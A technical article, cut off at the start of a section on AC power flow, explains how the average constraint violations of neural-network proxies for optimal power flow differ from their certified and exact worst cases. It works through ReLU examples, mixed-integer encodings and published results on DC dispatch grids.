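# Average-case benchmarks and certified worst-case bounds for learned decision makers

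## What a test score and a certified bound each say

A learned decision maker is a trained neural network whose output a person or machine acts on, such as a production schedule for power plants or a steering advisory for a pilot. Engineers usually judge one by its average error on a sample of inputs. For some networks, they can also use a verifier, a program that analyses the network's weights and proves an upper limit on its error over a whole set of inputs, including those nobody sampled. The average error and the proven limit measure different things, and they can differ more than a hundredfold for the same network.

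Power grids are a good example of the difference because engineers already specify the limits a decision must respect in megawatts.

### Optimal power flow

Optimal power flow (OPF) is the problem of deciding how much each power plant should produce so that a grid meets demand at the lowest cost. Each generator has a minimum and a maximum output, each line can carry only so much power before it overheats, and the voltage at every bus, or node of the grid, has to stay within a band. Carpentier formulated the problem in 1962. According to *optimal power flow and formulation papers*, a page from FERC, the US federal energy regulator, grid operators now solve some approximation of it yearly for planning, daily for the day-ahead market, and as often as every five minutes to balance supply and demand. NEOS Guide's case study *Optimal Power Flow* attributes the difficulty to the nonlinear, nonconvex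 functions that govern how power flows through a network, which mean that a solver can't rely on a series of small improvements to reach the cheapest answer.

The full nonlinear problem is called AC-OPF. Its linear approximation, DC-OPF, assumes that voltage magnitudes are uniform across the grid and that voltage angles differ little between neighbouring buses. It ignores line losses and reactive power, which supports voltage but does no useful work. Microsoft's *GridSFM*, a post announcing a neural network for the AC problem, reports that the DC version takes seconds to solve and the full AC version takes minutes to hours, but that the cost of a DC schedule can be more than 10% off the AC optimum when the grid is under stress. Solving time also varies from hour to hour. In the research paper on the same line of models, also titled *GridSFM*, Bhan, Yang and colleagues (2026) timed a standard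 solver on a Texas test grid at 24 seconds under nominal load and 83 seconds after the load rose by less than 10%.

Researchers are therefore interested in optimization proxies, which are networks trained to imitate the solver. A researcher solves many thousands of instances in advance and trains a network to map the loads to the solver's answers. The network can then compute a schedule quickly, in a single pass of multiplications and additions. A solver that converges has checked its answer against the limits, to within a small tolerance, but a proxy has no such step unless someone adds one. Its schedule may set a generator above its maximum output or send too much power down a line. The amount by which a decision exceeds a limit is its constraint violation.

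### Four numbers for one network

Any claim about violations needs an input domain, which is the set of inputs the claim covers, such as every load between 60% and 100% of its maximum. It helps to distinguish four numbers for a given domain.

- The average violation is the mean over inputs that a tester samples from the domain.
- The observed worst case is the largest violation that anyone has found, by sampling or by deliberate search.
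- The exact worst case is the largest violation over every input in the domain. It is a fixed property of the network, and usually nobody knows it.
- The certified bound is a proved ceiling: no input in the domain produces a larger violation.

They always fall in the same order on a line:

average ≤ observed worst case ≤ exact worst case ≤ certified bound

The first inequality compares the mean and the maximum of the same sample. More testing can only raise the observed worst case, and a better proof can only lower the certified bound. If the two are equal, that value is the exact worst case. All of this assumes a sound verifier, meaning one that never certifies a false statement.

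Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, measured all four for proxies that solve DC-OPF. On a test grid of 118 buses, the largest generator violation in each test sample averaged 8.21 MW, about 0.2% of the grid's maximum load of 4,242 MW. The largest violation across the 100,000 training and test samples was 149.4 MW. The certified bound was 997.8 MW, close to a quarter of the maximum load. (All three figures are means over five trained networks.) Their solver ran until it found an input whose violation equalled the proved bound, so 997.8 MW is also the exact worst case, provided that the neurons they fixed never switch. To shrink the problem, they had fixed every neuron that stayed on or stayed off across all 100,000 samples, but an input outside the samples might still switch one.

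Someone who had only the test average would have thought this a very good network.

### An example to check by hand

Suppose a grid has two loads, x1 and x2, each anywhere between 0 and 1, and write s for their sum. Suppose also that a network's schedule breaks some limit by the amount

v = 5·ReLU(s − 1.8) − 5·ReLU(s − 1.9)

where ReLU(z) = max(0, z) is the function that each neuron applies in most of the networks that researchers verify. Up to s = 1.8 both neurons output zero and there is no violation. Between 1.8 and 1.9 the first neuron is on, and the violation climbs from 0 to 0.5. Beyond 1.9 the second neuron cancels any further growth, so the violation stays at 0.5.

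If a test draws the two loads independently and uniformly, the inputs with s above 1.8 form a triangle in one corner of the unit square, with two sides of length 0.2 and an area of 0.02, so 2% of inputs violate the limit. A neuron whose threshold is t below the maximum sum of 2 has a mean output of t³/6 (for t up to 1), so the average violation is 5·(0.2³ − 0.1³)/6, or about 0.0058. The observed worst case depends on which inputs are sampled. A hundred random inputs have an 87% chance of including at least one violation, but only a 39% chance of including one of full size, because the triangle above s = 1.9 has an area of just 0.005. If the largest sum in the sample is 1.87, the tester records a worst case of 0.35.

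The simplest verifier proves a bound with interval arithmetic, which uses the lower and upper limits of the inputs to calculate limits for everything computed from them. Here s lies between 0 and 2, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.2, and the second's between 0 and 0.1. To get an upper limit on v, the verifier combines the largest value of the first term with the smallest value of the second, which gives 5·0.2 − 5·0 = 1.0.

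That ceiling is sound, but it is twice the true maximum. The first neuron reaches 0.2 only when s = 2, and there the second neuron outputs 0.1, not 0. Interval arithmetic misses this because it bounds each neuron separately, ignoring that both depend on the same s. The extra 0.5 is the relaxation gap, the part of a certified bound that comes from the verifier's approximations rather than the network. Someone who sees only the 1.0 cannot tell how much of it is gap, so a loose bound is weak evidence that a network is bad.

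We can easily do better with two neurons. Each neuron is either on or off, which gives four patterns, and the network is a linear function within each pattern.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Sums for which this happens | Violation | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | s up to 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | s from 1.8 to 1.9 | 5(s − 1.8) | 0.5 |
| on | on | s from 1.9 to 2 | 5(s − 1.8) − 5(s − 1.9) | 0.5 |
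| off | on | none | – | – |

The last pattern is impossible because it would need s to be both below 1.8 and above 1.9. The exact worst case is 0.5, and the four numbers for this network are 0.0058, 0.35, 0.5 and 1.0.

### Bound propagation and branch and bound

Each extra neuron doubles the number of patterns, so checking them all quickly becomes impossible. The networks that Venzke and colleagues studied had 150 neurons, which gives about 10⁴⁵ patterns. Practical verifiers instead rely on two ideas, often together.

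Bound propagation passes guaranteed lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer. Interval arithmetic is its crudest form. The main family of refined methods, CROWN, replaces the plain numbers with straight lines: for each neuron it finds one line that lies above the ReLU curve and one that lies below, and it keeps both as functions of the inputs, so that terms can still cancel later on. In the example, the first neuron's output is never more than 0.1·s, and the second neuron's output is never less than 0.1·(s − 1.9). Put together, these give

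v ≤ 5·0.1·s − 5·0.1·(s − 1.9) = 0.95

The terms in s cancel, and the bound falls only slightly, from 1.0 to 0.95. No other choice of one line above and one line below each neuron can give a tighter bound here, because at s = 1.9 any valid upper line for the first neuron is at least 0.19 and any valid lower line for the second is at most 0, so the bound is at least 5·0.19 = 0.95.

Branch and bound removes the rest by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately. In the example, the verifier splits on whether the second neuron is on. If it is off, s is at most 1.9, so the first neuron outputs at most 0.1 and v is at most 0.5. If it is on, s is at least 1.9, so the first neuron is on too and the formula simplifies to the constant 0.5. The upper bound is therefore 0.5 in both cases. The input with both loads at 1 reaches that value, so the bound is exact and the search ends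 after one split.

On a larger network, the procedure keeps splitting the cases that still have a high ceiling. It discards any case whose ceiling is no higher than a violation it has already found, so it avoids visiting all 10⁴⁵ patterns. If time runs out first, the highest remaining ceiling is still a certified upper bound on the worst violation, though a looser one. Venzke and colleagues got their figures this way, by writing each neuron's on/off state as a variable that must be 0 or 1 and giving the resulting problem to a commercial solver. They note that a run that stops early also gives a lower bound if the solver has found a feasible input by then. The number of cases can still grow exponentially, which limits the size of the networks that can be treated exactly.

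### Corners in high dimension

Two loads flatter random testing. Take ten loads instead, again uniform on [0, 1], with a network that violates its limit only when their sum exceeds 9.8:

v = 5·ReLU(s − 9.8) − 5·ReLU(s − 9.9)

The chance that a random input lands in the violating corner is 0.2¹⁰/10!, or about 3 in 10¹⁴. A tester who tried a million inputs per second would wait a little over a year, on average, for the first violation. The exact worst case is still 0.5, and the proof is the same few lines as before, because the network still has only two neurons to split on. Sampling takes longer when the violating region fills less of the domain, but the effort of a proof depends mostly on how many neurons can switch.

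A tester can also search for violations instead of sampling at random. One common method starts at a random point and follows the slope of the violation uphill, but in this example the slope is zero everywhere outside the corner, so a search that starts elsewhere has no direction to follow. Another method is to try the extremes. Setting each of ten loads to its minimum or maximum gives 1,024 combinations, and the one with every load at its maximum reveals the violation. The 118-bus grid has 99 loads and about 6 × 10²⁹ such combinations, and a trained network's worst input may not be among them. Search takes little compute and is worth doing, but it gives only an observed worst case. On the 118-bus grid, the largest violation found in 100,000 samples was only about 15% of the true maximum.

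### What a clean test set proves

Suppose a tester draws 5,000 inputs and finds no violations. If the network violates a limit on a share p of inputs, the chance that n independent samples contain no violations is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 5,000 and p = 0.06%, that chance is about 5%, so the tester can state with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.06%. In general, when no sample shows a violation, dividing 3 by the number of samples gives the approximate upper limit on the violation rate at 95% confidence. A claim of less than one violation in a million decisions therefore takes about three million samples without a violation.

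Whether 0.06% is low depends on the use. An operator who acts on a new schedule every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so a rate just under 0.06% would allow about 63 violations a year.

The calculation also requires that the samples be independent and that the network was final before the tester drew them. Researchers do not always keep to this. Venzke and colleagues, for instance, chose which version of the weights to keep by its error on the test set, so their test average is probably a little flattering. (Their certified bound does not depend on the samples in the same way, apart from the frozen neurons.)

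More importantly, the 0.06% holds only for the distribution the samples came from. The ten loads in the earlier example might instead all move together, as in a heat wave, so that each takes the same value u, with u uniform on [0, 1]. Their sum is then 10u, which exceeds 9.8 when u exceeds 0.98, or 2% of the time. The violation rate rises from 3 in 10¹⁴ to 1 in 50, although the network and the input domain are unchanged. A certified bound over the domain is the same in both situations because the proof does not depend on how likely any input is.

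A test set with no violations does not show how large a violation could be. If the factor 5 in the ten-load network were changed to 5,000, the worst violation would rise from 0.5 to 500, but every test result would very probably stay the same. A certified bound limits the size of violations but not their frequency. If tests put the rate below 0.06% and a proof puts the size below 1.0, then the average violation is below 0.0006, at the same 95% confidence and for the same distribution. The tests alone could not establish a limit on the average, because a rare violation, if large enough, could push the average above any limit.

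### Average violation as the standard metric in 2026

Current benchmarks for power-grid networks mostly report averages. *LUMINA* (Jin, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark suite for AC-OPF proxies. For each test sample, it computes the Euclidean norm of the power-balance errors at all buses and the Euclidean norm of the overloads on all lines. It averages each norm over the test samples, adds the two averages, and divides by the square root of the number of buses to make grids of different sizes comparable. The result is the suite's primary measure of feasibility and also enters the score used to choose between versions of a model. None of the suite's metrics is a maximum over samples.

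For one architecture with a fixed training budget, the violation score was about 0.07 on a grid of 30 buses, 0.69 on 118 buses, 15.4 on 500 and 15.6 on 2,000. The ordinary prediction error was about 0.001 on 30 buses and peaked at 0.019 on 57. It was lower at 500 buses than at 118, even though the violation score was 22 times higher. A reader who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem, so the violation score is an improvement in that respect. However, if we leave line limits aside and count one error per bus, a score of 0.07 fits both a network that misses the power balance by about 0.07 at every bus in every sample and one that is perfect on 99 samples out of 100 but misses by 41 at a single bus in the remaining sample.

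GridSFM, the Microsoft-backed network mentioned above, is a single model trained on 54 different grids. Bhan and colleagues evaluate its constraint violations on 100 held-out scenarios per grid. They average over all elements of a class, "violating or not", again so that the figures compare across grids of different sizes. After the model was fine-tuned on a 10,000-bus grid, its average line overload was 0.0024% of the line's rating. A connected grid with 10,000 buses has at least 9,999 lines and transformers, so the same figure could come from one line that runs 24% over its rating in every scenario while all the others stay within theirs. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, but we can't rule it out from the average. Their training loss includes a term for the largest error in each scenario, but their table of violations has no column for it.

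Two other papers from 2026 take a maximum within each test case but not across all test cases. *Scaling Laws of Machine Learning for Optimal Power Flow* (2026) averages the largest violation in each sample over the test set and calls the result "Mean Max Violation". *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2026) takes the largest power mismatch over all buses in each scenario and reports the median over scenarios, 498 of them for Texas. A median is even less sensitive to the tail than a mean, because the mismatch in nearly half of those scenarios could have been arbitrarily large without changing the reported number.

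A schedule's cost does not show whether it is feasible, because breaking a limit can make it cheaper. *ML-OPF-Bench* (2026) states, "Accuracy and cost do not certify feasibility." In its tests on a 300-bus grid under the DC approximation, one method came within 0.003% of the optimal cost, but its prediction error and total violation were both among the larger ones in the comparison.

### When an average is the right measure

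An average is the right measure when harm adds up, as generation cost does. Over a year of five-minute schedules, an operator's overspend is the number of schedules times the mean overspend, and an hour at 25% above the optimum adds about as much cost as ten hours at 2.5%. Microsoft's *Grid Small Foundation Model (GridSFM)* (2026), the model card for the May release, reports a median cost gap of 2.4%, a mean of 3.9%, and a few outliers near 25%. (The announcement gives a slightly lower median and mean, 2.23% and 3.41%.) For budgeting, the operator needs the mean, which already includes the outliers, so a proof about the single most expensive schedule would add little.

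An average also works well when a later step catches the mistakes. Bhan and colleagues use GridSFM's output as a starting point for a conventional solver, which then does its own checking, so a poor prediction wastes iterations but does no other damage. In their tests, the solver needed a median of 69 iterations from GridSFM's starting point, compared with 232.5 from a standard one and 26 from the true optimum. Slow cases can still get worse without changing the median much. On a French-derived grid of 6,470 buses, the fine-tuned model barely changed the median solving effort, but the number of iterations needed to finish 90 of the 100 cases rose from 233 to 340.

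Average error is a poor measure of the harm from line overloads. A line that runs 1% over its rating in a hundred separate intervals may suffer only some extra heating, while a single interval at 100% over can trip the line and shift its load onto neighbouring lines. Over the same period, both cases have the same average overload. The same problem arises with any decision that is hard to reverse, and in any setting where dangerous inputs are rare in the test data but tend to occur together. An average over random inputs also means very little if somebody can choose the inputs.

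A fair objection to worst-case figures is that the domain may contain inputs that will never occur. The 997.8 MW figure for the 118-bus grid comes from a domain in which each of 99 loads varies independently between 60% and 100%, and real loads do not behave like that. The remedy is to state a narrower domain and prove the bound again. Going back to the average would leave the operator with no bound, even for plausible inputs. Microsoft's model card for GridSFM excludes real-time operational decisions and safety-critical applications, and it identifies the main hazard as silently incorrect predictions that somebody trusts blindly in a real dispatch.

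## DC power dispatch: the exact worst case by mixed-integer programming

Venzke and colleagues were the first to compute exact worst cases for networks that predict power dispatch. They wrote the trained network, the grid's limits and the input domain as one mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimization problem with linear constraints and some whole-number variables. An off-the-shelf solver then searches for the loads that produce the network's worst schedule.

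### The problem and the network

Given a vector of loads p_d, DC-OPF asks for generator outputs p_g and voltage angles θ that

minimize cᵀp_g

subject to

- generation minus load at each bus = B_bus·θ
- minimum flow ≤ B_line·θ ≤ maximum flow, for each line
- minimum output ≤ p_g ≤ maximum output, for each generator

The vector c holds each generator's cost per megawatt, and the two B matrices describe how the lines connect the buses. The flow on each line is a fixed linear function of generation and load, so it can go into a MILP unchanged.

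The network takes the loads as input, passes them through three hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, and outputs a setting for every generator except the one at the slack bus. That generator produces the total load minus the others' output. Supply therefore always equals demand, but the slack generator has to absorb the sum of the other generators' errors. If nine generators are each set 10 MW too low, it must supply an extra 90 MW, even if that exceeds its capacity.

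Each load ranges independently from 60% to 100% of its maximum. Venzke and colleagues capped the range at 100% because DC-OPF often has no feasible solution above that. They drew 100,000 load vectors from this domain, solved DC-OPF for each, and trained on 80% of the results. They trained five networks for each of seven grids, from 9 to 300 buses, and report the means.

### One ReLU as four inequalities

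The encoding comes from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017), which applied it to image classifiers. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) extended it to neural networks that label a power system's operating point as safe or unsafe.

Write y for a neuron's input and z for its output, and suppose we have proved that y stays between l and u over the whole domain, with l below zero and u above it. Add a variable b that must be 0 or 1. Then z = max(0, y) is equivalent to

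- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ y
- z ≤ u·b
- z ≤ y − l·(1 − b)

The inequalities z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y hold for any ReLU, but they don't stop z from being too large, so the two inequalities containing b limit it from above. If b = 0, then z ≤ u·b becomes z ≤ 0, so the output is zero, and z ≥ y then requires y ≤ 0. The remaining inequality becomes z ≤ y − l, which has no effect because y is never below l. If b = 1, that inequality becomes z ≤ y, so the output equals the input, and z ≥ 0 then requires y ≥ 0. The limit z ≤ u has no effect in this case. The solver therefore has to choose a value of b that matches whether the neuron is on.

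The solver first lets b be a fraction, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. For the first neuron of the two-load example in the previous section, y = s − 1.8, l = −1.8 and u = 0.2, so the two inequalities with b are z ≤ 0.2b and z ≤ y + 1.8 − 1.8b. Adding nine times the first to the second cancels b and gives 10z ≤ y + 1.8, or z ≤ 0.1·s, which is the same upper line that bound propagation used.

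If l and u were set loosely, to −10 and 10, the encoding would still be exact for whole-number b. For fractional b, it would give only z ≤ (y + 10)/2, which allows an output of 5.1 from a neuron that never exceeds 0.2. The solver would have to split many more cases before its ceiling became useful. This is why so much of the work in these papers goes into finding tight values for l and u.

### The program and its two numbers

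To find the worst generator violation, the solver maximizes

ν_g = max(p̂_g − p_max, p_min − p̂_g, 0)

where p̂_g is the network's schedule and the maximum runs over all generators. The weights are constants. The variables are the loads, every neuron's input and output, and the binaries. The constraints are the load limits, the linear equations between layers, the four inequalities for each neuron and the formula for the slack generator. The maximum in ν_g gets some binary variables of its own. For lines, the objective is the largest amount by which any flow exceeds its line's rating, in either direction.

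While running, the solver tracks the worst violation found so far and a certified upper bound on the worst violation possible. The difference between them is the MILP gap. When the gap reaches zero, within a small floating-point tolerance, the result is exact. The solver also returns the load vector that causes the violation, so anyone can confirm it by running the network on that vector. If the solver stops before the gap closes, the exact worst case lies somewhere between the two numbers. Venzke and colleagues ran all their violation programs to a gap of zero.

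### Making the program smaller

By default, a network with 150 neurons needs 150 binary variables. Venzke and colleagues used three techniques to keep the mixed-integer program manageable.

During training, they gradually set the smallest weights to zero until 80% of all weights were zero, which left fewer terms in the constraints. Sparsity can make verification much faster. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) verified a small digit classifier on 19% of images with an hour allowed for each. After they trained for sparsity and removed small weights, they verified it on 89% with two minutes each.

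They also tightened l and u in stages. Interval arithmetic gave the first limits for each neuron. The solver then minimized and maximized each neuron's value, first with the binary variables allowed to take fractional values and then with them restricted to 0 or 1. Tjeng and colleagues found that looser limits slowed the solver on their own digit classifier. The mean solving time rose from 0.08 seconds to 56 seconds when they computed l and u for all possible images instead of only the small region around the image under test.

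Finally, they fixed the neurons that never changed state on any of the 100,000 samples. On average, 17.1% of neurons were always on and 39.4% were always off, which left about 65 of the 150 binary variables free, or about 4 × 10¹⁹ on/off patterns.

With all three in place, a laptop took an average of 3.4 minutes to calculate the limits and 1.4 minutes to solve both violation programs.

Tjeng and colleagues could handle image classifiers with more than 100,000 ReLUs, compared with 150 here, but each of their proofs covered only tiny changes to one image. Most neurons can't switch within so small a region. A proof about a dispatch network covers the full range of every load.

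### Does fixing neurons keep the proof intact?

Using sparse weights does not invalidate the proof, because they are already part of the network when it is verified. Tightening the limits is also safe if the new limits are proved. Fixing neurons based on their behaviour on samples, however, may invalidate the proof.

Venzke and colleagues credit the idea to Xiao and colleagues, but the two papers do different things. Xiao and colleagues call a neuron stable only if its input keeps the same sign for every allowed network input, and their verifier establishes this from proved bounds. In an appendix, they also remove neurons based on their behaviour on training images, but they remove them from the network itself and then verify the changed network. The proof is therefore sound for anyone who deploys that version.

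The error in the dispatch case depends on how the program is written. If b is fixed at 0 and the four inequalities stay, they force y ≤ 0, so the solver can consider only loads that keep the neuron off. The load vector it finds does produce the violation it reports, but an excluded load could produce a worse one. If the program instead replaces the neuron with a constant zero and drops the condition on y, it describes a slightly different network, and the result could be too high or too low. The paper says only that the neurons are fixed to their status and the binaries are eliminated, which fits either version.

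Random sampling can miss inputs that would switch a frozen neuron. When many loads are sampled independently, total demand stays close to the middle of its range, which runs from 60% to 100% of the maximum. If the 118-bus grid's 99 loads were all the same size, total demand would average 80% with a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points, and the most extreme of 100,000 samples would be near 75% and 85%. The real loads differ in size, so the spread is somewhat wider. A neuron that turns on only when total demand passes 90% would look permanently off in these samples, but it would matter at the edge of the domain, where the worst cases lie.

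The condition stated earlier for the 997.8 MW figure therefore applies to all the published values, including the certificate for the 57-bus grid described below. One can fix this by proving, layer by layer, that each frozen neuron's input keeps its sign, and restoring the binary variable for any neuron that fails. This is trivial for the first layer, because interval arithmetic gives exact limits when the inputs vary independently. With about 85 frozen neurons per network, the check looks feasible, although the program could become much harder to solve if many of them fail.

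### Results on seven grids

The table gives violations in megawatts. The average is over test samples, and the observed worst case is over all 100,000 samples.

| Buses | Loads | Generators: average | Observed | Exact | Lines: average | Observed | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 0.07 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0.02 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 21 | 0.00 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 39 | 21 | 0.71 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 1.02 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
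| 57 | 42 | 0.24 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 | 99 | 8.21 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 1.35 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162 | 113 | 9.11 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 2.07 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
| 300 | 199 | 15.33 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 96.13 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

The exact worst-case violation averages 6.7 times the observed one across generator and line limits. The largest ratio is 32.7, for line limits on the 118-bus grid. That grid also has the largest generator violation relative to grid size, at 23.5% of maximum load.

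Sampling underestimates the worst generator violation by a larger factor as the number of loads grows. The largest violation found in 100,000 samples is within about 10% of the exact worst case with three loads, but only about an eighth of it with 199. The ratio of the exact violation to the sampled one rises at every step down the table, from 1.1 to 7.7, although the number of samples and the size of the neural network stay the same.

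On the 57-bus grid the solver found that no load vector in the domain overloads a line. Testing had found no overloads there either.

The slack generator accounts for many of the bad cases, as expected, because it absorbs the other generators' errors. It had the worst generator violation in 18 of the 35 networks, and in 24 of the 35 the worst overload was on a line connected directly to the slack bus. This suggests that part of the problem comes from how the network's output is converted into a schedule. Spreading the leftover power across several generators might reduce the worst case without retraining, although Venzke and colleagues did not test this.

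### Comparing the network with the true optimum

A constraint violation depends only on the neural network's own schedule. Finding how far a generator's setting can be from its optimal value, or how much more the schedule can cost than the cheapest one, also requires the optimal schedule. That schedule changes with the loads, so the program must contain a second optimization problem that computes it.

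Venzke and colleagues replaced the inner problem with its Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard method for linear programs. These conditions state that a feasible schedule is optimal exactly when every constraint can be given a multiplier such that the multipliers balance the generators' costs and a limit's multiplier is positive only if the schedule is exactly at that limit.

The condition on prices and limits is awkward, because it says that the product of two variables is zero. For a generator's upper limit with price μ ≥ 0, they replaced the product with a binary r and a large constant M:

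- p_g ≥ p_max − M·r
- μ ≤ M·(1 − r)

If r = 0, the generator runs at its limit and the price can be positive. If r = 1, the price is zero and the generator can run anywhere in its range. M has to be large enough not to exclude a true optimum. They set it to 100,000 and checked afterwards that it did not bind at the solutions they found. This makes it unlikely that M excluded a worse case, but does not strictly rule it out.

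Every limit needs its own binary, which makes the problem slow to solve. The 118-bus grid has 186 lines and 19 generators with two limits each, so the conditions add 410 binaries to the 65 or so from the network. They add 936 on the 300-bus grid. The four smallest grids took 0.3 minutes on average for both questions, and the 118-bus grid took 25.6 minutes. The solver did not close the gap within three hours on the 162-bus and 300-bus grids.

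On the 118-bus grid, the worst generator setting differed from the optimum by 265.7% of the generator's range, compared with 35.0% over the samples. The error can exceed 100% because nothing keeps the network's output within the range. The worst excess cost was only 1.6% of the cost at full load, but a small excess cost doesn't make the schedule acceptable if it breaks limits.

Smaller networks make the program easier to solve. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis, 2021) used three layers of 20 neurons and also reported values for the 162-bus grid. On that grid, a conventionally trained network had a worst excess cost of 58%, against an average of 0.45%. Adding penalties in training lowered the worst violations. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) later introduced a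 more compact formulation for the cost error.

### Worst cases at the edge of the domain

In all of these results, the worst inputs lay on the boundary of the domain, but this need not hold for every ReLU network. Within one on/off pattern the network is linear, so the violation peaks at a corner of that pattern's region, and that corner can lie inside the domain.

The likelier explanation is that few training samples have many loads near their extremes at once, so training does little to reduce the network's error there. Beyond the last point where a neuron switches on or off, the network's output is linear, but the optimal schedule changes slope each time another generator or line reaches its limit. The error then grows with distance and is largest at the edge of the domain.

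Venzke and colleagues tested how quickly the worst case shrinks when loads are kept away from the edges of their range. Without retraining the networks, they recomputed the worst cases with each load restricted to between 0.6 + δ and 1.0 − δ of its maximum. At δ = 0.08, a range of 68% to 92%, every worst-case figure on the 39-, 57- and 118-bus grids was below 20% of its original value. For the 118-bus generators, that means less than 200 MW.

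The networks do this well in the smaller box even though it contains almost no training data. With 99 loads, the chance that a random sample has every load inside the narrower range is 0.6⁹⁹, or about 1 in 10²². The samples surround the box, and the networks evidently interpolate between them much better than they extrapolate past them.

They advise training the network on a wider domain than the one in which it will operate. If the worst case is unacceptable, they suggest widening the training range, retraining, and verifying again on the original range. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, since they narrowed the verified domain and did not retrain on a wider one. Widening the range is also difficult at the upper end, because DC-OPF often has no solution above 100% load, which means there are often no correct answers to train on. An operator who needs the network to work right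 up to full load therefore can't surround that region with training data.

*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment for the nonlinear AC problem on grids of 57 to 793 buses, using certified bounds in place of exact values. For networks that output generator settings directly, nearly all the bounds fell close to zero as the domain shrank, and at most 5% of the original bound remained. For networks that output voltages, large bounds persisted even in very small domains. Giraud and colleagues attribute these large bounds to the nonlinear formulas and the verifier's approximations, so they are weak evidence about the networks themselves.

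### Grids of up to 2,869 buses

*Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow* (Nellikkath, Chatzivasileiadis and colleagues, 2024) later applied the method to DC-OPF neural networks for grids of 300, 793, 1,354 and 2,869 buses. The networks again had three hidden layers, of 50 neurons each (100 for the largest grid), and each load again ranged from 60% to 100%.

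These networks add a step that clips each output to the generator's limits, using two extra ReLUs per generator. Because no generator can then violate its limits, and no slack generator balances the system, errors appear as a mismatch between total generation and total load.

The algorithm attacks the gap from both sides:

1. It takes the fifty samples with the largest violations and follows the slope of the violation uphill from each, returning any load that leaves its range to the nearest limit. This gives the solver a bad input to start from.
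2. It computes l and u for each neuron with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors, for 10 seconds per neuron. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) had already shown how to rewrite power-grid problems in the standard form that such verifiers accept.
3. It passes the starting point and the limits to a commercial MILP solver, which runs for up to five hours.

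The next table shows the results. Imbalances are percentages of the grid's maximum load, and overloads are percentages of the line's capacity.

| Buses | Violation | Test average | Worst in dataset | After uphill search | Solver's best | Certified bound | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | imbalance | 0.23 | 6.24 | 13.64 | 14.39 | 14.39 | 2 h 7 min |
| 300 | overload | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.6 s |
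| 793 | imbalance | 0.27 | 8.68 | 28.89 | 29.71 | 61.76 | over 5 h |
| 793 | overload | 0.00 | 20.87 | 35.34 | 36.16 | 64.27 | over 5 h |
| 1,354 | imbalance | 0.16 | 24.48 | 24.67 | 24.69 | 24.69 | 2.5 min |
| 1,354 | overload | 0.18 | 1.50 | 1.53 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 35 min |
| 2,869 | imbalance | 0.21 | 11.91 | 23.00 | 23.01 | 77.75 | over 5 h |
| 2,869 | overload | 0.19 | 17.02 | 41.64 | 42.45 | 123.54 | over 5 h |

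The times must exclude the computation of l and u, because one of the times is shorter than the 10 seconds spent on a single neuron.

On the 1,354-bus grid, the network's exact worst imbalance is 24.69% of maximum load, or about 30,000 MW, while its average imbalance is 0.16%. The dataset contained a sample almost as bad, so testing would have come close to the exact worst case, but on the 300-bus grid it would have found less than half of the worst imbalance. Nobody could have distinguished these cases from the test results alone.

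The number of buses is a poor predictor of solving time. The solver found the exact worst-case imbalance for the 1,354-bus grid in two and a half minutes. After five hours on the 793-bus grid, it had only narrowed the value to between 29.71% and 61.76%, even though that case has the same number of hidden neurons and fewer generators to clip. The exact value is probably closer to the lower figure, because the uphill search had already reached at least 94% of the exact value in the cases that finished, and five hours of solving barely improved on its result in the others. But this extrapolates from a few networks and proves nothing about the unfinished cases.

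The limits on the neurons made most of the difference. With limits from interval arithmetic, the certified imbalance on the 300-bus grid was still 41.33% after five hours. The older method of tightening with small MILPs brought it to 31.25%, and α,β-CROWN to the exact 14.39%. The network was the same each time, so everything above 14.39% was relaxation gap. (For overloads on the 1,354-bus grid the paper contradicts itself: one table gives solving times of about two hours for both older methods, while another shows their bounds still well above the exact value.)

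The older method's failure on 300 buses is surprising, since the violation programs had taken only minutes in 2020. One difference is that clipping adds 114 ReLUs on this grid. But Nellikkath and colleagues also do not describe using sparse weights or fixing neurons based on their behaviour on samples. Much of the earlier speed may have come from those two shortcuts, of which only the second weakens the proof.

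The 1,354-bus grid still appears to be the largest with an exact result for a dispatch network. Work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly pursued other goals. Giraud and colleagues moved to the AC problem and settled for certified bounds, noting that exact methods are typically restricted to moderately sized networks under linear constraints. *E-Globe* (2026) presents a general method for bringing the upper and lower bounds within a chosen tolerance ε of each other, and mentions power grids as a motivation. The annual verification contest includes AC dispatch networks, but *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a yes-or-no task, deciding whether the worst violation stays below a given threshold. The organizers adjust the threshold and the size of the input region according to whether a gradient search easily finds a counterexample. A "yes"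 certifies the threshold as an upper bound but doesn't show how far below it the exact worst case lies.

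## AC power flow and line switching: bounds when the physics is nonlinear

The MILP method works for DC dispatch because everything in the program is linear except the on/off variables. The full AC equations multiply voltages together, which makes the exact worst case so hard to compute that researchers usually settle for an upper or lower bound. Two studies led by Samuel Chevalier prove one of each.

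### Products of voltages

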